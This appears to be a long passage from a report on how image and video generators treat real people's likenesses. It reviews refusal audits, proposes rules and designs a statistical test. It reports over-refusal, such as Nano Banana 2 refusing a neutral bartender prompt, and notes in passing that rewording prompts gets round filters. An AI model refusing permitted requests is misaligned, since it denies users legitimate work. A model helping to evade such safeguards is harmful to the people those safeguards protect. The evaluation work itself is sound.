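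### Repeated requests and changed rules

Greene and colleagues sent identical prompts each week for 18 weeks to see whether a service's answers stayed the same. They usually did not. Only three prompts were blocked by the same service every week. One, based on a headline from the conservative outlet Newsmax, asked for a photograph of Kamala Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden.

Rewording a prompt made a large difference at OpenAI. The researchers wrote two versions of every prompt with the same meaning. When OpenAI blocked one version, it blocked the other only 25 per cent of the time, not much higher than its overall rate of 17 per cent. Stability AI blocked both versions 96 per cent of the time. In Sony's later test, Google's Nano Banana refused 4 to 39 per cent of requests that described celebrities, depending on the form of the description.

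Stability AI treated differently worded prompts consistently, but its treatment changed abruptly over time. It blocked fewer than 1 per cent of prompts until late October 2024, then 64 per cent from two weeks before the presidential election until two weeks after it. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's published policy. A test run only in mid-October would have missed the stricter treatment that began a week or two later.

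On 10 October 2025, Sora produced a video resembling the Ukrainian president from a request that described him without naming him. On 15 and 16 October, the same request failed on several accounts. OpenAI may have tightened a filter in between, or the first result may have been luck, but two or three attempts are too few to tell.

In a 2024 test of 400 prompts, OpenAI's automatic rewriting for DALL·E 3, its image model at the time, removed politicians' names from 99 per cent of the prompts it passed on. For example, it changed "Tim Walz" to "Caucasian male politician". In March 2025, in its best-known policy change, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, but nobody has published a rerun of the same prompts.

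Sony's test allows a partial comparison, because it included both DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 1, which OpenAI released after the change. GPT Image 1 refused 16 per cent of prompts, against 11 per cent for DALL·E 3, but it produced recognisable subjects more often, 40 per cent against 18. Counting only refusals would therefore make GPT Image 1 look like the stricter model. These totals include characters and logos as well as people.

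Google's rules seem to have moved in the same direction. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Google and OpenAI did not allow AI images and video of public figures in 2024, and that AI companies were now abandoning such restrictions. Nano Banana Pro's nine pictures of public figures fit that account. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories*, the main audit from 2024, found election disinformation in 41 per cent of tests on four tools, but it cannot serve as a baseline because it did not test Google's.

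### Who the person is

No test has measured whether a model treats living and dead people differently when the requests are otherwise the same. The Epstein test did not, because every picture paired Epstein, who is dead, with a living man, and only the living man changed. Sora 2 treated the two groups differently by design, blocking living public figures and allowing historical ones. EnterpriseAM reported that users made videos of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, falling out of his wheelchair after a fighter hit him and being trampled by a bull. Such clips show what Sora allowed, but not how often it refused other requests about the dead.

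Evidence on whether models treat political parties differently is also weak. Greene and colleagues tested two Republicans, Donald Trump and J.D. Vance, and six Democrats. During the weeks around the election, Stability AI blocked 96 per cent of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent of those about the others. Both Republicans but only two of the Democrats were on a ticket, so a simple comparison of parties would make Stability AI look protective of Republicans when it may only have been protecting candidates. The prompts also came from real headlines, and some politicians attracted more hostile ones. A fair test would put politicians from each party into the same scenes.

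In a NewsGuard test, Gemini refused to show Epstein with Trump but showed Epstein with Benjamin Netanyahu, Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Keir Starmer. Google had no general ban on pictures of Trump, since Nano Banana Pro had drawn him in a false news broadcast two months earlier. Gemini may have protected an American president more than foreign leaders in this scene, but NewsGuard made only one such comparison.

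How well a model can imitate someone also depends on how famous they are. In *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* (2024), AlgorithmWatch tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E with harmless prompts about German candidates for the European Parliament from the main democratic parties, such as a candidate giving a speech to a crowd. The tools rarely produced anything that could pass for the real candidate, probably because most were not well known. A local mayor may therefore be hard to imitate without an uploaded photograph, whatever the company's rules.

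### Harmless requests and satire

A tool that refuses everything would get a perfect score from NewsGuard. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image models, has the same problem in one of its two parts, which counts refusals as safe responses. The other part therefore uses harmless prompts, on which every refusal is a mistake.

Two newer models differ greatly in how often they refuse. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests image models for stereotypes, reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, including 44 per cent of prompts about race and 29.9 per cent of prompts about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3 per cent. Some refused prompts were neutral, including one about a bartender who had just taken an order, which Nano Banana 2 refused all three times. The prompts concerned groups and occupations, not named people, but the results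 still show that a company can allow a fake broadcast by a president on one image tool and refuse a picture of a bartender on another.

OpenAI measured how often Sora 2's final check blocked acceptable videos and how often it allowed prohibited ones. It wrongly blocked 1.3 per cent of acceptable videos in the category of political persuasion. For nudity and sexual content, it wrongly blocked 2.4 per cent of acceptable videos that used someone's likeness and 3.8 per cent of those that did not. OpenAI drew its test prompts from attempts to break the rules, so these rates do not show how often the check would wrongly block an ordinary satirist's videos. The results do not include error rates for the rule on likeness itself. OpenAI's report on Images 2.5 gives no rate for harmless requests refused.

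*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compares how often language models refuse text jokes when the speaker and the target swap places. The models refused jokes by men about women, and by teenagers about older people, more often than the reverse. They seldom refused jokes people made about their own group. A model whose refusals depend on the speaker might also treat a comedian and a rival campaign differently when they ask for the same sketch about a mayor, but the experiments did not include named people.

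No published audit has measured how often current models refuse requests for harmless satire of named politicians, such as a drawing of a mayor as a comic-book villain. Greene and colleagues come closest, but they asked for realistic photographs and counted blocks without judging which ones were justified.

### The size and age of the tests

Companies have replaced several of the models in these tests. The table covers the main ones from 2024 onwards.

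| Test | Systems and date | Requests to each system | Method of judging | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, StarryAI, August to November 2024 | 7,200 | Services' error messages | OpenAI has released several newer image models |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | Sora 2, October 2025 | 20 claims, up to three attempts each | NewsGuard analysts | OpenAI closed Sora in 2026 |
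| Chomnalez and Rubinson | Nano Banana Pro, late 2025 | 30 | NewsGuard analysts | Google has released Nano Banana 2 |
| NewsGuard's Epstein test, reported by AFP | Grok Imagine, Gemini, ChatGPT, early 2026 | 5 | NewsGuard | OpenAI has released Images 2.0 and 2.5 |
| Blachez and colleagues | ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live, Alexa+, early 2026 | 60 | NewsGuard analysts | No repeat of the test |
| Hoag and colleagues | Fourteen image models, March 2026 | 1,809 | Error codes and an AI judge | Newer versions of GPT Image and Nano Banana exist |
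| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2, 2026 | Roughly 6,000 | Count of missing images | OpenAI has released Images 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Images 2.5, September 2026 | Total not published | Automated grading by the company | Current model |

### Likely causes

Some services check requests against lists of blocked terms. OpenAI says in its report on Sora 2 that it uses such lists. Hoag and colleagues infer that the strictest services they tested use lists of names, because those services refused names far more often than descriptions. However, the models refused famous subjects only 1.2 times as often as obscure ones, and a list should protect famous people much more than that. The companies may have long lists, or other checks may have caused many of the refusals. Users can often get round such safeguards by rewording their requests or choosing a model that has none.

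The second likely cause is the training data. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four downloadable models on the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, using face-recognition software to compare the generated pictures with real photographs. The more views a person's page had, the closer the likeness tended to be, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the researchers changed a few letters in a famous name, the models typically invented a stranger's face. This shows that models learn to connect names with faces. It does not prove that the number of training pictures decides how well they learn, because the study used fame as a stand-in for that number.

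Two versions of Stable Diffusion XL drew the actress Casey Wilson recognisably, while two versions of Flux drew generic women. Some users speculate that Flux's developer removed names from the captions of its training pictures. The software's scores agreed with human judgements less well for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, so automated counts of likenesses may be less accurate for those groups.

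A model can also associate a role with a particular appearance. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that most models drew Nintendo's Mario when asked only for a video game plumber. "Walter White" may produce Bryan Cranston's face in the same way, but that is an inference. The closest direct evidence comes from NewsGuard, whose analysts asked Nano Banana Pro for a picture of a news broadcast. They named only the channel, and the tool added one of the channel's real presenters, Nicolle Wallace. It may have learned the connection in training or looked it up.

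A third cause is that companies such as OpenAI check the request and the result separately. These checks can disagree, and a small change in wording can affect the outcome of any of them. DALL·E 3 also rewrote the prompt, and Greene and colleagues think this probably explains why OpenAI treated two versions of the same request so differently. Outside testers usually cannot tell which check stopped a request, because the services return the same error code for every check.

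Companies also change their rules in response to complaints and events. OpenAI changed its rules because of complaints from Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate. Stability AI's rules were stricter for four weeks in 2024, apparently because of the election, though the only evidence is the timing.

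## Writing a rule for a model and testing it

Published audits mostly count refusals, but a count doesn't show which ones were mistakes. To judge that, a tester needs a rule for what the model should have done, and whoever trains the model needs the same rule.

### Six questions in order

A model, or the system around it, can ask these questions about each request.

1. Would people who know a particular real person's face, voice or work recognise that person in the result? If not, nobody's likeness is at stake, though copyright and other rules still apply.
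2. Does the request need the person, or only a role the person played? If the role is enough, the model leaves out the actor's face and voice.
3. What is the result for? An advertisement needs the person's consent, and so does a realistic performance that replaces the person's own work. Jokes, news and stories about the person do not.
4. Could a stranger who has only the file take it for a record of real events? If so, the model makes it evidently artificial or, for news and history, builds an explanation into the file.
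5. Would it do serious harm? The model refuses sexual content about a real person, fraud, and false statements of fact that viewers may believe, even if the user promises a label.
6. Has the person consented or objected? A record of consent permits an advertisement or a realistic likeness, but not the serious harms. An objection settles doubtful cases, but does not stop evident satire of a public figure.

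Sexual content involving children has to be banned separately, because the first question would allow it when the child is invented. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists child abuse material among its red lines. It also distinguishes rules that nobody can override from defaults that a user or developer can change. The procedure needs both. Its rules against serious harms are fixed, while using a drawn style instead of a realistic one is a default that a record of consent can change.

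The footballer who plays a king in a fantasy film passes all six questions, because nobody would mistake the film for news and he does not act for a living. The NO FAKES bill would still make the film risky to publish. A company that wants its output to be safe under the bill could require the person's consent for every realistic leading role.

| Question | What the model can see | What it has to guess |
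|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Names, descriptions, uploaded pictures, sometimes the finished output | Whether people would recognise a face that nobody named |
| Person or role | Whether the user named the actor, the role or both | Which face a user who typed only "Walter White" expects |
| Purpose | The user's wording, a script or brief, the type of account | Whether the stated purpose is true |
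| Realism | The requested style and the finished output | What remains after somebody crops or reposts the file |
| Serious harm | The scene and the claims in it | Whether a claim is false and who would believe it |
| Consent or objection | Any records the company supplies | What a person with no record would want |

The model's evidence is weakest on the user's purpose, since anyone can type "for satire". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) suggests a way round this. It describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by judging whether the output was safe instead of whether the user meant well, and by penalising unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. For likenesses, this means giving most weight to a purpose that is visible in the output, such as advertising when it includes a soap bottle with a price. A purpose that only the user can vouch for should count when a lie would do little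 damage.

The finished output is usually better evidence than the request for recognising a real person, but checking each catches cases the other misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers 685 pictures that an automated grader judged to break the company's rules. Checking the prompt would have caught 77 per cent of them, checking the image 87 per cent, and doing both 96 per cent. The prompts covered all kinds of prohibited content, so the figures for likenesses alone may differ.

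A model maker can also find out in advance which faces a model has learned. Alper and colleagues generated four pictures for each name and measured how similar the faces were to each other and to faces generated for other names. The faces for a name tend to look alike if the model has learned that person's face, and to vary if it is inventing one. For well-known people, the method distinguished real names from slightly altered ones with 90 per cent accuracy in one model and 78 to 83 per cent in three others, without any photograph of the person. It might also show whether "Walter White" always produces the same man's face, though Alper and colleagues tested people's names, not roles. Someone who knows the series would still have to check whether the man is Cranston.

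### Alternatives to refusal

A flat refusal withholds even the harmless parts of a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to react to a chatbot's replies to sensitive questions, some of which came with a harmful motive. A general answer without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive made almost no difference to their reactions, and people liked full compliance best even when the motive was harmful. User satisfaction is therefore a reason to choose a gentler reply, but it shouldn't determine what the model allows.

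The general answers in that study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything had been left out. A model should not copy this. If it gives Walter White a stranger's face, it should tell the user. The user may hold a licence for Cranston's face, and a user who isn't told may keep rewording the request.

There are four main alternatives, and they distribute the costs differently.

When a request is about the role, giving the character a different face from the actor's makes little difference to the user. The same change ruins a biography of the actor or a joke about him. It protects the actor well unless the image appears in an advertisement and the costume still brings him to mind, which can be enough for a legal claim in California.

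A drawn style gives up realism, which some satirists want. It mainly protects the person depicted from being misrepresented, and that protection remains after reposting because the image is still visibly a cartoon. It doesn't help an actor whose complaint is that a soap maker used his likeness without paying him.

A label burdens the user least but leaves most of the risk with the person depicted. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a warning does not cancel the effect of a fake confession. Labels can also harm other people. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which reviews research on labels, lists studies in which they increased belief in misleading content that had no label.

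Asking about the purpose of a request takes the user's time and some privacy, and users can lie, so it is worthwhile only if an honest answer would change the result. For a drawing of Walter White, "Is this for an advertisement?" is a useful question unless the model would refuse either way. The model also needs a default because automated requests may have nobody there to answer.

OpenAI has tried building such alternatives into image generation. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 tries to turn a prohibited request into an acceptable picture. Before safety checks, the share of pictures that broke the rules fell from 22 to 7 per cent. After the checks, 99 per cent of outputs were safe in both modes, so the main benefit was that users were more likely to get a usable picture instead of being blocked.

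### Three policies

Some companies might prefer a simpler rule than six questions, and the simplest is to require consent for every realistic likeness. This rule protects people who have never heard of the model, and it applies before a video spreads. It's also easy to test, because a tester only has to check whether the result is realistic, whether it shows a real person and whether a consent record exists. But it lets politicians veto realistic satire, and it would have stopped a digital Olivia de Havilland in a drama like *Feud*. It also requires consent from dead people, who can't give it, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that imitates someone in writing.

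The opposite default, which Joanne Jang defended at OpenAI, is to allow likenesses unless the person opts out. It favours speech, spares the company from judging who is important, and requires only a quick check of a list. But the people depicted have to protect themselves by opting out, and the list helps only if the system notices that the output shows someone on it. A user who types "Walter White" may get Cranston's face even after Cranston has opted out. If every opt-out is absolute, politicians can also veto depictions of themselves, which the policy was meant to prevent.

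Case-by-case judgement can follow the distinctions that courts and legislators draw, such as the one between a biography and an advertisement. In principle it makes the fewest mistakes, but users cannot predict its decisions, and a small change of wording can reverse them, as OpenAI's treatment of reworded prompts about politicians showed in 2024. It also gives most power to whoever writes the training examples, whose sense of what is funny or offensive may differ from the public's.

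The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. The model should require consent by default for advertisements, realistic stand-ins for performers and realistic pictures of private people, because the harm is hard to undo and the user can usually ask permission or choose someone else. Obvious satire of public figures should need no consent, and its subjects should not be able to opt out. The model then has to use judgement in a smaller group of cases, such as realistic historical scenes and fantasy films. An opt-out is most useful there because it settles doubts that the model cannot.

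### Private people and children

When a request concerns a private person, the model usually has an uploaded photograph and perhaps a claim such as "my colleague agreed". That claim is enough for a birthday cartoon, where a lie would do little harm, but not for a realistic video of the colleague drunk at work. A drawn style also helps less than it does with a politician, because classmates or neighbours will know whom a humiliating cartoon shows, and the cartoon seldom serves the public interest. A private person caught up in a news event should count as a public figure only for that event.

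This strictness has drawbacks. For example, someone making a film about their own childhood may need to show relatives who are dead or refuse to answer. A model can instead offer drawn scenes, or actors' faces that resemble nobody in the family.

A parent's permission can cover ordinary family pictures of a child, but a model should not make realistic invented scenes of famous children or mock a politician's young child. The model will often have to guess a person's age, and when in doubt it should treat the person as a child, even though it will then wrongly refuse some requests involving young-looking adults. The system card for OpenAI's Images 2.5 mentions several separate sets of tests for higher-risk categories involving minors, which is sensible because a single average could hide failures in those categories.

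Testers should check whether a model refuses sexual requests about children at the request stage, before any image is made, and with legal advice, because making a sexual image of a child can itself be a crime. For other tests, they can use adult volunteers or invented faces. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), which tests models that interpret pictures, used only public figures and synthetic faces, and did not insert living actors, singers or heads of state into its altered images.

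### Verdicts on the five requests

| Request | Consent for realistic likenesses | Allowed unless the person opts out | The six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap advertisement with Cranston's face | Refuse the face | Allow if Cranston has not opted out | Refuse the face and offer a new character |
| Walter White with another face | Allow | Allow | Allow, after checking that the face is not Cranston's |
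| The mayor as a villain | Allow a cartoon, refuse a lifelike version | Allow if she has not opted out | Allow in an evident costume |
| An invented actress | Allow | Allow | Allow, and change the face if somebody recognises it |
| A singer chatbot labelled parody | Refuse her voice or face, allow text | Allow if she has not opted out | Refuse a stand-in and offer an invented star |

The soap advertisement fails the rule because of its purpose, and adding a label would not change that. A company with an opt-out policy would need a separate rule for advertising, since publicity law protects Cranston even if he has not opted out. The soap maker has no licence from the studio either, so the best offer is a new teacher with his own name and look. If a customer has contracts with both Cranston and the studio, and the company has checked them, the customer should get the advertisement.

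Reasonable rules for the redrawn Walter White differ in how they treat the studio's rights. One company may refuse named characters without a licence, while another may allow fan pictures and respond to complaints. Both should refuse to use the character in merchandise without permission.

The model should make the mayor's video with an invented villain instead of the Joker, but it should not add a believable crime, such as a bribe from a named developer. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes a study in which fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected them, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. The study is a reason to avoid a lifelike video of something she might have done. Lost support alone is no reason to refuse, since satire may legitimately lose a mayor votes. Companies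 that ban campaign use would refuse the request anyway. Some states may also require a notice on realistic versions. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, 31 states had laws on political deepfakes by April 2026, and most exempted material with a disclosure.

The request for an invented actress is innocent, and the model cannot know that she resembles a real one unless it compares her with a file of real faces. Companies may reasonably disagree about whether such a file is worth the loss of privacy. Without one, the film-maker should show the face to several people who watch a lot of current films before releasing anything, and ask the model for a new face if they name the same actress.

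The chatbot fails because it takes the singer's place with her fans. A company could allow a text version that made fun of her instead, as long as it never claimed to be her or invented secrets about her. Any version that clones her voice should need her consent. An invented star who makes fun of celebrity culture avoids the problem.

### A test with 40 matched pairs

A good first test would measure how often a request for a character produces the actor's face, since nobody has published that figure. A tester could choose 40 actors, each famous for a different role, and write two advertising requests for each. The two requests would be identical except that one names only the role and the other also names the actor. Neither should produce the actor's face, so every image in which the actor is recognisable is a mistake.

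The tester sends each request ten times, because one answer is an unreliable sample. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small language models under 20 settings each. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests received different verdicts under different settings. Copyright requests were the least stable in the model examined most closely. Image services may be more or less stable, but a tester can't tell from a single run.

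The test should record three measures.

- The rate of wrongful outputs is the share of answers to forbidden requests that contain what the rule forbids.
- The rate of wrongful refusals is the share of answers to permitted requests that the model refuses. It needs a second set of pairs, such as 40 cartoon scenes that each feature two politicians from different parties in turn, matched for office and fame.
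- The gap within pairs is the difference between the two sides' rates, calculated for each pair and then averaged. In the politicians' set it should be close to zero.

Hoag and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, pictures with a recognisable subject and pictures without one. Anyone testing this rule also needs a category for useful alternatives, such as a drawn version with an explanation. Before the test, two people should each write down the correct verdict for every request, and any requests they disagree on should be reported separately.

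Ten runs of 40 requests give 400 answers per side. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent answers. At a rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 points either way.

That interval is too narrow, because answers to the same request resemble one another. If a model has learned Cranston's face well, all ten pictures will show it, and the last nine add little information. If all ten answers to each request were the same, the test would have only 40 independent answers and the interval would be 15.5 points either way.

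*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate cases in between. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs and ρ measures how alike the answers to one request are, from 0 to 1. The median ρ on programming problems was 0.744. At that value, ten runs give a factor of 7.7, so the interval is √7.7, or 2.8, times as wide, about 13.6 points either way. Likeness requests may have a lower ρ if many are borderline and the model's answers to them vary between runs, so testers should estimate ρ from their own results.

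Resampling by pair handles this without a formula. The tester draws a pair at random from the 40, returns it, and repeats until 40 have been drawn, so some pairs come up more than once and others not at all. Each drawn pair keeps all 20 of its answers. The tester calculates the average gap across the 40 drawn pairs, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results. The remaining range is the 95 per cent interval.

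Suppose a name filter catches some requests, so the actor's face appears in 50 per cent of answers when the request names only the role and in 30 per cent when it also names the actor. The average gap is 20 points. If the gaps of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 40 points, then with 40 pairs the standard error is 40/√40, or 6.3 points, and the interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. Treating all 800 answers as independent would give about 13 to 27. A test of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of about 18 points. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many pairs.

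Adding new pairs helps more than adding runs. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from easy to hard, ten runs remove 60 per cent of the variance of a single run, and no number of runs can remove more than 67 per cent. Under the same assumptions, 80 pairs with five runs each would need 800 answers, the same number as 40 pairs with ten runs each, and would make the interval for each side's rate about a quarter narrower. Ten runs are still useful in a first test because they show which requests the model decides inconsistently.

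### Common mistakes

Pairs must be independent of each other. Forty scenes with Cranston test only one actor, so a tester resampling by actor would have a single group. Forty pairs split evenly among five kinds of request give only eight of each. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that resampling by group gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups, so a test this small can suggest a difference between kinds of request but hardly establish one.

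Detecting rare failures takes more requests than detecting common ones. If 400 answers to 40 forbidden requests never show the actor's face, the tester might infer a failure rate below 1 per cent. But if each request either always fails or never does, the result is compatible with failure on about 7 per cent of similar requests. Resampling does not help, because every draw from a set without failures also has none. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, and harmful answers were so rare that the method became unstable and disagreed with the ordinary calculation about whether a difference was significant.

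An automatic judge can distort the results more than chance does. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures really show the actor, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those but also 20 per cent of the others. It will report 27 per cent, and a true gap of 20 points will look like 14. Hoag and colleagues' judge tended to report too many recognisable subjects. *Mandela-Bench* found that models rely on memorised famous images instead of the picture they are given, so a judge shown Walter White's hat and glasses on a stranger may report Cranston. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the error from the choice of judge and prompt does not shrink as a test grows, so using the same judge on more pictures does not correct this. People who know the actor's work should check a random sample, including pictures the judge passed, without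 seeing the request.

Two AI judges that usually agree may both be wrong. Larsen's judges agreed on 89 per cent of answers, but most answers were refusals, so the judges would often have agreed by chance.

A tester who compares many subgroups will also find differences that are due to chance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 comparisons of identical groups produce one false finding on average. OpenAI noted that its significance tests for Images 2.5 did not adjust for this. The tester should choose one main comparison before the test and treat the rest as leads to check in later tests.

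Miller advises against turning down a model's randomness to get steadier answers, because the setting can change the behaviour under test. Testers should use the product as customers do, run the two sides of the comparison in random order and record the dates, since Stability AI's blocking changed abruptly in late October 2024. They can also borrow a check from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) by comparing two batches of identical requests to the same model. If the batches clearly differ, something other than the wording is affecting the results.
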